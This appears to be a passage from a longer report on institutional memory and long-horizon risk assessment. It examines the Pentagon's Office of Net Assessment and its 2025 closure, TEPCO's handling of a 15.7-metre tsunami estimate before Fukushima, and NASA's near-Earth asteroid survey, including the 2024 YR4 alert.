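The Office of Net Assessment, a small unit inside the Pentagon, compared American military power with that of rival countries and tried to see where the balance was heading over the next 20 to 30 years. It had no particular disaster to rule out, unlike the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition and particle colliders, but it belongs among these cases because it looked much further ahead than any leader's term of office. A president serves for about eight years at most, so a leader who ordered an assessment would probably be gone before events showed whether it was right. The office had to carry its work from one administration to the next, and for four decades it did so under the same director.

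### What a net assessment is

A "net" assessment compares the two sides. Intelligence agencies study foreign forces and the armed services study their own, so somebody has to combine the two. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), an official list of Pentagon posts by the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, summarises the directive that gave the director this job. He was to compare the standing, trends and future prospects of American military power with those of other countries, and so identify threats and opportunities early.

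The office's best-known product was an assessment of the standoff in Central Europe. To take an invented example, suppose that in the 1970s the Soviet Union has twice as many tanks there as its opponents. An analyst doing a net assessment starts with that ratio, then asks how many of the tanks work, how fast each side can bring up reinforcements, and whether cheap anti-tank missiles are making tanks less useful. If missiles are improving faster than armour, the side with fewer tanks may do better to buy missiles than to build more tanks.

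The office's dozen people could not do all this work themselves. According to *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the office held thousands of war games over the decades, often with the armed services or think tanks, and produced countless studies. It also championed ways of fighting, including Air-Sea Battle, a plan for a war with China in which stealth bombers and submarines would destroy Chinese long-range radar before a larger naval assault.

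Much of a net assessment is judgement about how the parts fit together, so a single measurement cannot bring it up to date as one did for the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. Secrecy made the reasoning even harder to pass on. Many of the office's products were highly classified, and the political scientist Eliot Cohen wrote in 2019 that some went to only one or two readers.

### One director for forty-one years

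Andrew Marshall ran the office from November 1973 to January 2015, under eight presidents, and retired at 93. At 20% annual turnover, the rate in the dam example, the office would have changed directors about eight times in that period.

*The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, by Andrew Krepinevich, a defence analyst who once served on Marshall's staff, describes how the office worked. It had about a dozen people and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year, tiny by Pentagon standards. It sent its findings straight to the department's senior leaders so that officials in between could not block or weaken them. Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of whatever most people currently believed.

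Marshall's office sat near the top of the hierarchy, where Stark found memory shortest, but Marshall himself stayed. Even so, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that the office's influence often varied with the defence secretary's priorities and his relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s, but a secretary with other interests could stop reading the office's assessments.

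The office is hard to separate from Marshall, who developed its method as well as running it. The 2015 handover is the best available evidence of how it fared without him. Andrew May served as acting director for four months, and then Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over and stayed for almost ten years. The office survived its founder's departure, but its work seems to have shifted. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* cites a Washington Post report that Baker's appointment reflected the wishes of Ashton Carter, then defence secretary, who wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as the long-term studies. Near-term questions tend to crowd out long-term ones because officials want them answered quickly, though no public evidence shows how far this happened under Baker.

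By then, much of the office's knowledge was held by people who had left. At 20% turnover, only one or two of a dozen staff from Marshall's last year would still have been there in 2025, and military officers usually move on faster than that. Former staff had taken jobs across the defence world. James Roche became secretary of the Air Force, and Krepinevich went on to lead the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Former staff like these could preserve the method and teach it, as the Zero Carbon Hub's staff did with their knowledge of housing, but they could not give a new defence secretary a reason to want it.

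Marshall's reputation had probably given some protection to the office, which survived a round of budget cuts in 2013, when he was 92. His successor had the same title and formally the same access, but the office closed while he was director.

### The closure and the argument over it

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the office, according to a memo that Breaking Defense obtained. Civilian staff were to move to other "mission critical" jobs in the department, military staff were to return to their services, and the Pentagon's chief buyer was to end all the office's contracts. Hegseth also gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with his priorities. The instructions Breaking Defense reported did not cover the office's files or unfinished studies.

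The same order ended the roles of both the staff and the outside researchers, so neither group remained to brief the other's replacements. The loss was less final than a mass dismissal, since the civilians were still in the department and a colleague who knew whom to call could reach them.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, had told Hegseth in January that he should shut the office, The Independent reports. Grassley thought it was wasting money and not performing its mission. On 7 February he wrote to ask for details of the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and its contracts over the previous decade. Other critics complained that it had too often ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats that might never arrive.

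Grassley said that closure would save more than $20 million a year. That is about one dollar in every 40,000 of the Pentagon's budget, and slightly more than the $10 million to $20 million a year that the New York Times gave as the office's cost. He also charged that the office had largely stopped writing the net assessments it was set up to produce. If he was right, even $10 million a year was too much. He asked about the period since 2007, when Marshall, the founder, still had more than seven years to serve, so any neglect could have begun under him. A published schedule would have made the charge easy to check without revealing secrets, because anyone could have seen when a date passed with no assessment delivered.

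The office's defenders point to China. Krepinevich writes that in the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to become a responsible partner, the office's analysts concluded that China meant to build the power to overturn the American-led order. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, told the New York Times that the present looks a lot like the Cold War and that the department was discarding an office that had helped leaders through that period. In Singapore, *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (Yang, 2025) argued that closing the office would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and help China.

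The China forecast is impressive if it was as clear at the time as it looks now. But an office that spends fifty years looking for future threats will be right about some of them, and a fair assessment would also count the predicted threats that never came. The studies needed for that are mostly secret. Krepinevich used to work at the office, and Mahnken now leads the think tank that Krepinevich once ran. They know the office's work far better than most of its critics do, but they are also the people most likely to think well of it.

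The Pentagon promised to rebuild the office, but *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) quotes its spokesman as saying that the new office would be "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". Marshall's rule had been "We're here to inform, not to please." An office that follows the secretary's priorities can do useful work, but it is badly placed to tell him that they are wrong.

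On 24 October 2025, about seven months after the closure, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office at a lower rank and with a smaller budget. Yet in August 2026 the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office still listed both the office and the post of director as disestablished, and named no director after Baker. Both accounts may be right, because the restored office could rank below the level that the list covers. In the same chapter of the list, the term of the last holder of a privacy post ends on the day Hegseth demoted that post. If the restored office does rank below that level, it lacks the feature that Marshall's design depended on most, a director who answered to the secretary. It is unclear how many of the old staff came back, or whether anyone finished the studies that the order had interrupted.

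### A testing office with a law behind it

Hegseth could close the Office of Net Assessment by administrative action, but not the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The testing office's history since May 2025 is a fair test of what a legal mandate adds.

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), dated 27 May, Hegseth ordered the office to drop all "non-statutory or redundant functions" and carry out its core legal duty with 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office had previously been authorized to have 126 civilians, according to the Arabic-language site Lebanon24, relaying an article from Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine. Military Times' *Hegseth directs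 reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he replaced the office's head at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

There was a case for cutting because, as a former senior defence official told Defense One (2025), the armed services run the tests and write the first evaluations themselves, and the office adds a separate judgement. Whether that judgement is worth the money depends on how often it differs from the services' own and whether anyone acts on it when it does. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon official, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the Air Force's own testers may lack the clout to get a fault fixed. He also said "you can't just grab off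 the street" the contractors who know how to test a complex weapon.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The office had lost expertise in fields including electronic warfare. A halt to a support contract also disrupted its access to test data for about two months.

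The office had fewer weapons programmes to oversee as well as fewer staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its list after Hegseth's order. Some had been cancelled or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Lebanon24 instead reports a fall from 251 programmes to 152. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from 1.4 to 2.8 on Breaking Defense's figures, and from 2.0 to 5.1 on Lebanon24's. These ratios are only a rough guide to workload, because not every civilian follows a programme.

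The officers warned GAO that weapons might now reach troops with faults that nobody had recorded. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) stresses that GAO had found a risk, not an actual case. The officers also had an interest in saying that they were overworked. Still, a clean record after one year is weak reassurance, because a radio that an enemy can jam works normally until an enemy jams it. The person who would have noticed the weakness in testing may have left.

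The law did preserve the testing director's position and the office's core duty. The official list that includes the director of net assessment as a former position names Amy Henninger as the current director of testing. Because the law defines the testing office's duty, GAO could examine whether the office was still able to meet it, in an audit the Senate had requested. As a result, the public knows much more about what the testing office lost than about what the Office of Net Assessment lost.

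But the statute did not prevent the loss of the experts, and Hegseth could see from its wording where to cut, because any work that Congress had not written into law became a candidate for removal. The wording can also become outdated, as Brookhaven's safety review did. The services now buy more weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and action officers fear that the services could use it to avoid some tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* raises the question of whether the office needs explicit legal requirements to oversee such programmes.

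The office's written record has also become harder to reach. According to Lebanon24, the Pentagon took 25 years of its annual reports off public view in 2026, arguing that adversaries could use AI to assemble unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable. Critics replied that some direct links still worked, in which case the removal would hinder ordinary readers more than a determined adversary. LaPlante had described the annual report as the way the press and Congress hold everyone to account.

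Another law should have made the Pentagon consider such losses beforehand, because it forbids the secretary to reduce the planned civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the impacts. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the department eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and that GAO found it had neither evaluated the effects nor made a plan to do so. The Pentagon said it was evaluating the findings. Two months earlier, Russ Vought, the White House budget director, had reminded departments that GAO's views are "not binding".

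## The tsunami estimate at Fukushima, 2002 to 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 off north-east Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Seawater knocked out the emergency generators, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. For three years its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had held a calculation that a tsunami there might reach 15.7 metres.

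Unlike the Pentagon's testing office, which lost people who could have noticed a fault, TEPCO kept people who knew about the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate and promoted at least one of them. Its assessment failed for other reasons, which two official inquiries and several courts have examined.

### From 3.1 metres to 15.7

TEPCO obtained its licences between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption that no tsunami would exceed 3.1 metres. One of the two inquiries, the cabinet-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, traced this figure to a single tsunami, which came from Chile in 1960 and reached that height at a port 40 kilometres south of the plant.

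In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. The Society based it only on past tsunamis whose heights were fairly well documented, and did not state the method's limits. TEPCO used the method to estimate a tsunami height of 5.7 metres, which it later revised to 6.1 metres. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, the company then raised pumps and made buildings more watertight.

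Five months later a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term evaluation of the sea floor off the same coast. It dealt partly with "tsunami earthquakes", which occur close to a deep-sea trench and raise much larger waves than the shaking on land would suggest. The seismologists concluded that one of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

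They counted three such earthquakes along the trench in about 400 years. If earthquakes strike at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − *e*⁻⁰·²²⁵, or 20%. A single earthquake breaks only about a quarter of the trench, so the published figure for any one stretch, such as the sea off Fukushima, was about 6%, or roughly 1 in 530 a year.

TEPCO had reason to return to the question in 2006, when Japan revised its guidelines on earthquakes and nuclear plants and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told every operator to check its reactors against them. An earthquake that damaged another TEPCO plant in 2007 gave it a further reason. Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023) reports that a TEPCO subsidiary produced the figure of 15.7 metres in March 2008. Its engineers had taken a model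 of an earlier tsunami earthquake, which struck about 200 kilometres north of the plant, moved it to the sea off Fukushima and calculated the height of the resulting wave. A second calculation used the Jogan tsunami, which hit the region in 869 and whose sand deposits geologists were then mapping.

| Date | Highest wave at the plant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | 3.1 m | Chilean tsunami of 1960 |
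| 2002 | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | Civil engineers' method |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | Government evaluation of 2002 |
| 2008 | Over 9 m | Jogan tsunami of 869 |
| 11 March 2011 | Over 15 m | The tsunami itself |

### Referred for further study

In June 2008 TEPCO's engineers reported the 15.7-metre estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. He decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its method. TEPCO regarded the new figure as hypothetical because it came from modelling a past earthquake in a place where none like it had occurred. The company set aside the Jogan figure because geologists had not agreed on a model of that earthquake.

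It was reasonable to seek a second opinion on a disputed estimate, but the referral did not commit TEPCO to act by any particular date, and the plant kept running in the meantime with defences for a wave of about 6 metres. The choice of the society as reviewer was also questionable. Parliament's inquiry (NAIIC) found in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) that power companies had been improperly involved in drawing up the society's 2002 method, and that NISA had accepted the method without examining its validity.

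The safety check came closest to setting a deadline for the tsunami question. TEPCO left the question to its final report on the check, according to the company's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012). The final report was due in June 2009, but NAIIC found that TEPCO had postponed it to January 2016 on its own. NISA knew the work was late and did not insist that TEPCO finish it.

A press report reposted as *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) says that the estimate had reached Ichiro Takekuro, the executive in charge of nuclear plants, by June 2010, but that the board never discussed it. TEPCO held central meetings on risk, which covered matters such as public trust and idle reactors. Their list of risks never included a severe accident, because the company considered nuclear safety a job for the department that dealt with the plants.

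Suppose a manager takes over a department in 2009 and reviews its list of open questions. The entry for "tsunami height" has a note that the civil engineers are studying it. Somebody seems to be dealing with the question, so she turns to problems that nobody has dealt with. Two years later she hands the list to her successor with the same note. She has broken no rule, and neither manager has decided that the plant is safe against a 15-metre wave. Seven and a half years passed between the referral and the new date for the final report, long enough for three or four successive managers.

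The earthquake is also unlikely to strike during any one manager's posting. At 1 in 530 a year, the chance over a two-year posting is 0.4%. Of every 100 managers who put the question off, more than 99 would move on and never learn that the decision had been a bad one.

TEPCO was still aware of the tsunami danger in March 2011. On 3 March, eight days before the tsunami, it asked the ministry that was revising the long-term evaluation to change its wording. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the Investigation Committee's final report, the company thought the draft read as if earthquakes like Jogan had happened often. On 7 March it presented its tsunami calculations to NISA at a short meeting. Muto was by then a vice-president, and Masao Yoshida, one of the managers responsible for the question in 2008, was running the plant.

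TEPCO had failed to keep proper diagrams of the plant's pipework, which slowed the workers who were trying to release pressure from a reactor. Better filing would have helped them, but it would have done little about the tsunami estimate, which the company could find whenever it wanted. A deferred assessment needs a date on which someone must decide, and a rule for what to do if the experts still disagree. At Fukushima, the rule might have been to fit watertight doors first and debate the sea wall afterwards.

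Others put more weight on attitudes. International House of Japan (2026) reviews the lessons of the accident and quotes an American industry body's view that TEPCO might have coped better with the tsunami if its staff had been used to challenging assumptions. That may well be right, but TEPCO's engineers did challenge the old figure and produced a better one, and no procedure obliged their superiors to act on it.

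### Two or three years in a post

NISA could have set the deadline. It received TEPCO's first tsunami report in 2002 and made no particular comment. TEPCO gave it the results of new calculations in August and September 2009, and again at the meeting in March 2011, but the agency never asked for extra protection. NAIIC also found that NISA kept no records of its evaluations of the plant's tsunami defences, or of its instructions to reconsider them, so a new official could not have learned from the files what predecessors had asked for.

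The Japan Times' *Nuclear reform will be uphill slog* (2011) explains that senior Japanese civil servants customarily change jobs every two or three years. At that rate, an official who received the evaluation in 2002 would have had about three successors by March 2011. Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's head at the time of the accident, had changed posts six times in ten years and had handled everything from the budget to the gas industry. The turnover calculation in the first section treats departures as chance events, but these departures followed a regular schedule.

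Frequent moves give officials a wide view of government and can keep them from growing too close to one industry. But they did not keep NISA's staff at a distance from the nuclear industry. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so its staff could expect to move between regulating the industry and promoting it. An official who has been in post for a year also has to rely on a company's engineers to explain its risks. NAIIC concluded that the regulators' lack of expertise led to "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

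Stark found that expert agencies have the best institutional memory because their specialists stay. NISA had the duties of an expert agency but moved its senior staff around as a central department does.

Urgent work also drew NISA's attention away from the tsunami estimate. In 2002 the agency had to deal with TEPCO's falsified inspection records, and in 2007 with the damaged plant. The Investigation Committee found in *Wrap-up and Recommendations* that such cases left NISA unable to attend properly to medium- and long-term problems that it knew were important. Experts had been labelling very rare earthquakes and tsunamis "residual risk" or "remaining challenges" and not pursuing them further.

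A review held every ten years could have brought the subject back. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired several government panels on nuclear safety, told the committee that he had meant the second round of reviews to cover accidents caused by outside events such as earthquakes. In 2003 NISA made the reviews compulsory, but they no longer gave it the operators' calculations of accident probabilities, which were the part that mattered here. Even Kondo's panel on safety goals had discussed earthquakes, fires and volcanoes but never tsunamis.

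NISA also had reason to avoid new safety measures because they could look like an admission that its past assurances to residents had been wrong. In 2006 it opposed a proposal, based on new international guidance, that everyone within 3 to 5 kilometres of a plant should leave at once if a severe accident threatened to release radiation. NISA argued that the existing emergency zone of 8 to 10 kilometres was enough. It also said that, after years of telling residents that a major accident would not happen, it would find it very hard to tell them to prepare for one.

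Both inquiries recommended changes to regulators' careers. The Investigation Committee recommended lifetime careers with long practical training, and NAIIC called for a strict "no-return rule" to stop staff from going back to the bodies they came from. Japan replaced NISA in 2012, but new staff rules take time to produce experts. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency was still urging the new regulator to develop its training, and that inspections still tended to follow a checklist of minimum requirements.

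### High ground at Onagawa

The same tsunami struck other nuclear plants, and the US National Academies compared five of them on the north-east coast. One was Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima. The wave there was about 13 metres high, but the reactors shut down safely.

In the late 1960s, when Tohoku Electric was choosing the height of its Onagawa site, its early estimate of the largest tsunami was only about 3 metres, much like TEPCO's. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who sat on the company's advisory committee, knew the region's history of great tsunamis, including Jogan, and argued for far higher ground. The company built at 14.8 metres. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a bluff more than 30 metres high down to 10 metres, which brought the reactors closer to bedrock and made it cheaper to pump seawater for cooling.

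Hirai died in 1986, but his decision protected the plant for another 25 years. Once the reactors stood on high ground, nobody had to remember why, and no later manager could save money by lowering them. At Fukushima, safety depended on the willingness of successive managers to spend money in response to a new estimate.

Onagawa escaped more narrowly than the story makes it seem. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the top of the wave, and water still got into the basement of one building. People also remember Hirai because he turned out to be right. Other engineers have presumably insisted on expensive safety margins too, but they aren't remembered because no disaster ever tested those margins.

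Tokai Daini, a plant farther south, is a better comparison for what TEPCO could have done in 2008, because its owner changed an existing plant in response to a new tsunami estimate from Ibaraki, the local prefecture, in 2007. The owner raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there, high enough to overtop the old wall. Workers had not finished sealing the new wall, so water entered one section and disabled one of the three emergency generators. The other two kept running and powered the reactor's cooling.

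The comparison is a little unfair to TEPCO, because adding 1.2 metres to a wall around some pumps was much easier than protecting a site against water nearly 6 metres deep. But the work at Tokai helped even though it was still unfinished when the tsunami came, more than three years after the new estimate.

### What TEPCO could have known

Although it is easy to pick out the most accurate estimate after a disaster, TEPCO's managers in 2008 had several tsunami estimates, ranging from 6 to 15.7 metres, and no way of knowing which would prove correct.

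Experts disagreed about the 2002 evaluation. Several seismologists interviewed by the Investigation Committee agreed that hardly anyone had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along that trench, but they were split on whether a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. Many believed that earthquakes repeat past patterns, so a place with no record of one was unlikely to produce one. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a leading supporter of the evaluation, replied that the historical record was far too short to show this. The evaluation's preface included a warning about errors in the probabilities, added at the request of the government's disaster-management office.

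The Central Disaster Management Council, another government body, had also declined to use the evaluation. It held 17 expert meetings between 2003 and 2006 to decide which earthquakes the region should prepare for. Many members wanted to include places with no record of large earthquakes, but the council left these places out because its choices would create legal duties to draw up plans, and officials thought such duties needed firmer evidence. TEPCO's hesitation looks less unusual given that the government's own planners were unwilling to act on the evaluation.

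The real wave came from a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, which releases about 16 times as much energy as the magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the model. The wave seems to have combined two kinds of tsunami that scientists had studied separately, one starting near the trench and the other closer to land. The estimate of 15.7 metres was therefore very close to the true height partly by luck. Shimazaki later withdrew part of his theory.

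These points are good evidence that nobody predicted the 2011 disaster, but they are a weaker defence of doing nothing, because doubt about an estimate should reduce its weight without reducing it to zero. Even if TEPCO had given the 2002 evaluation only a 50% chance of being right, and assumed there was no risk if it was wrong, the chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima would still have been about 1 in 1,100 a year, or 2.8% over 30 years. TEPCO itself had calculated that the earthquake could cause a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The company had earlier estimated the chance of any tsunami exceeding its design height at around 1 in 10,000 a year and judged the risk acceptable. NAIIC accused it of using probabilities when they were low, but calling the method too uncertain when someone proposed basing safety requirements on it.

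It is harder to show that acting on the estimate would have prevented the accident. A sea wall takes years to build, and one designed for the modelled wave might have had gaps where the real wave came in. Watertight doors and rooms, or backup power on higher ground, would have depended much less on predicting the wave's direction. NAIIC also suspected that the earthquake had damaged the oldest reactor before the water arrived, although nobody could inspect the equipment to check.

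In a later handbook, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers acknowledged that its members had failed to estimate the earthquake and tsunami of 2011. Its 2002 method had excluded tsunamis for which no records survived. This was a sensible way to avoid speculation, but it made the method poorly suited to finding the largest wave in a thousand years.

### The rulings of 2025

NAIIC wrote in 2012 that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". Japan's Supreme Court has since ruled otherwise, though on a narrower question.

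Prosecutors at first declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel twice overruled them, and court-appointed lawyers brought Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, to trial. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* describes the charge as negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly patients evacuated from a local hospital, and injuries to 13 others. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in 2023; Katsumata later died.

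In a decision dated 5 March 2025, the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final. Newsday reports that the court held the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. Japan Press Weekly (2025), a Communist Party newspaper that opposed the ruling, adds that the judges doubted the credibility of the 2002 evaluation, on which the 15.7-metre estimate depended.

In the second case, shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO more than 13 trillion yen, then about 99 billion dollars. The court found "a considerable scientific reliability" in the evaluation, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), and held that operators must guard against even a remote possibility of an accident. It objected less to the referral than to the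 failure to protect the plant while the civil engineers deliberated.

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order. It too found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports, and said that the data available at the time gave them no sense of urgency. This ruling matters more than the acquittal for how companies treat uncertain warnings. An acquittal establishes little about good practice, because a criminal court must be sure of an individual's guilt before convicting, but the executives also won the compensation case, which required less proof.

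The anti-nuclear group CNIC traces both outcomes to a Supreme Court ruling of June 2022 that the state did not owe victims damages. The majority reasoned that a sea wall built for the modelled tsunami would probably not have kept out the actual one. One of the four judges wrote a long dissent.

Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the High Court's reasoning "logically flawed", according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*. He argued that since nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis, the court's reasoning would mean nobody could ever be liable for neglecting them. He probably goes too far, since a company that ignored an estimate most experts accepted would be in a weaker position than TEPCO was. But the rulings do protect executives while experts disagree, and executives can prolong that period by referring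 a question for further study. A duty to reassess on a fixed schedule, like the one American law imposes on the nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, at least limits how long anyone can postpone a question.

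## The search for dangerous asteroids since 1992

TEPCO went years without deciding what to do about its tsunami estimate because it had no deadline. By contrast, when a telescope reports a new position for an asteroid that passes near the Earth, computers recalculate its orbit and the chance of a collision without an official having to ask. The programme behind these calculations has run for almost thirty years, although no asteroid has caused a large loss of life in modern times.

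### Two targets

In the early 1990s astronomers were discovering only a few near-Earth asteroids a month. Congress asked NASA how to speed up the search, and a NASA workshop responded in January 1992 with *The Spaceguard Survey*, a report named after the asteroid search in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. It proposed a network of telescopes in both hemispheres that could find as many as a thousand a month. NASA estimated that with this network, a nearly complete census of the large asteroids would take about 25 years instead of several centuries.

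In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) told the House science committee that hardly anyone outside the committee supported the work when he presented the report in 1993. In August 1994, less than two weeks after fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, the committee asked NASA to catalogue within ten years every asteroid and comet wider than one kilometre that crosses the Earth's orbit. In 1998 NASA set up a small programme office with the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth objects of that size by the end of 2008.

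By 2003 the search had progressed enough for NASA to ask a study team what to do about smaller objects. In December 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. NASA estimates that an object of that size hits Earth about once every 5,000 years and releases the energy of 150 megatons of TNT, three times as much as the largest bomb ever exploded.

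| Target | Deadline | Found by 2014 | Found by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of objects over 1 km | End of 2008 | 862, about 95% | 874, about 95% |
| 90% of objects over 140 m | 2020 | 10% or 24% | 11,373, about 45% |

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) estimates that 50 of the largest objects and 14,000 of the others remain to be found. The census of large asteroids therefore took about as long as the 1992 workshop had forecast. The second target is still far off. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, said that about 40% of the asteroids it covers had been found, according to The Washington Times (2026).

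NASA's Office of Inspector General has published two figures for the share of dangerous asteroids found by 2014. *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) put it at about 10%, while *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) gives 24% for September 2014. Astronomers calculate the share by dividing the number found by the total, which they estimate from samples of the sky. They have probably lowered that estimate since 2014, which would raise the percentage without any new discoveries.

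Finding an asteroid changes the risk assessment, even though it doesn't change the asteroid's orbit. Suppose asteroids more than one kilometre wide hit the Earth once in a million years on average, and astronomers have found 95% of them and shown that none of these will hit in the next century. The chance of such an impact in any one year of that century falls from 1 in a million to 1 in 20 million. This assumes that the undiscovered 5% are no more dangerous than the rest, which is uncertain because telescopes on the ground are worst at finding dark asteroids and those that approach from the direction of the Sun. The estimate also leaves out comets from the outer solar system, which would give much less warning.

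### Reassessment without a decision

Professional and amateur astronomers send the positions they measure to the Minor Planet Center, a NASA-funded clearing house in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its computers compare each report with the known orbits. If nothing matches, they calculate a first orbit and publish it so that other observatories can look for the object. Sentry, a system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, continually scans the latest catalogue for possible impacts over the next hundred years. The European Space Agency (ESA) and a third group, NEODyS, run similar systems, so comparing the results has a good chance of revealing an error in any one of them.

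In this report's terms, the Center and the laboratory are the custodians, and every new observation is a review trigger. A committee could not keep up with the number of observations. According to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), the Center's director told Congress in 2025 that it processes more than 50 million a year. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) lists 1,905 objects on its risk list, nearly all of which will turn out to be harmless.

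The routine can also work quickly. In the early hours of 1 January 2014, a survey in Arizona detected an object two or three metres wide. The Center and the laboratory each calculated that it would enter the atmosphere that day, most likely off West Africa.

In 2014 NASA had no official procedure for deciding whom to warn about a possible asteroid impact. A policy directive of January 2017 introduced one, which requires NASA to tell the White House, Congress and other departments if an object wider than 10 metres has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The agency chose that threshold when it had no particular asteroid to consider, and first needed it for a serious threat eight years later.

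### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 the ATLAS telescope survey photographed a previously unknown asteroid from Chile. It was about 60 metres across, big enough to destroy a city. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. The survey sent its measurements to the Minor Planet Center three hours after the first image. Observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia found the object again, and the Center announced it as 2024 YR4 about twelve hours after its discovery. All three monitoring systems then identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

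The probability of impact passed 1% in late January, and NASA informed the rest of the American government, as its directive required. NASA also coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies. On 29 January the network issued its first notice of a potential impact, which it sent to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs and to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, the forum in which space agencies would plan a deflection.

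ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that the agency's estimate of the asteroid's chance of hitting Earth peaked at 2.8% on 18 February 2025. According to Live Science's *That's Zero Folks!*, NASA's estimate reached 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. On 19 February, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's estimate. NASA's had fallen to 0.28% by 21 February, and on 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave 0.004% and ended the alert.

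The estimated probability of an impact often rises like this before a near miss, even when the astronomers have made no mistake. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with the Earth somewhere on it. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of the line, and the probability of an impact is 1%. Better observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to 430,000 kilometres and still includes the Earth, the probability rises to 3%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Another observation may shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the probability drops to almost nothing. (The real calculation gives some positions more weight than others.) If the 3% estimate is accurate, 97 out of 100 such alarms should end this way.

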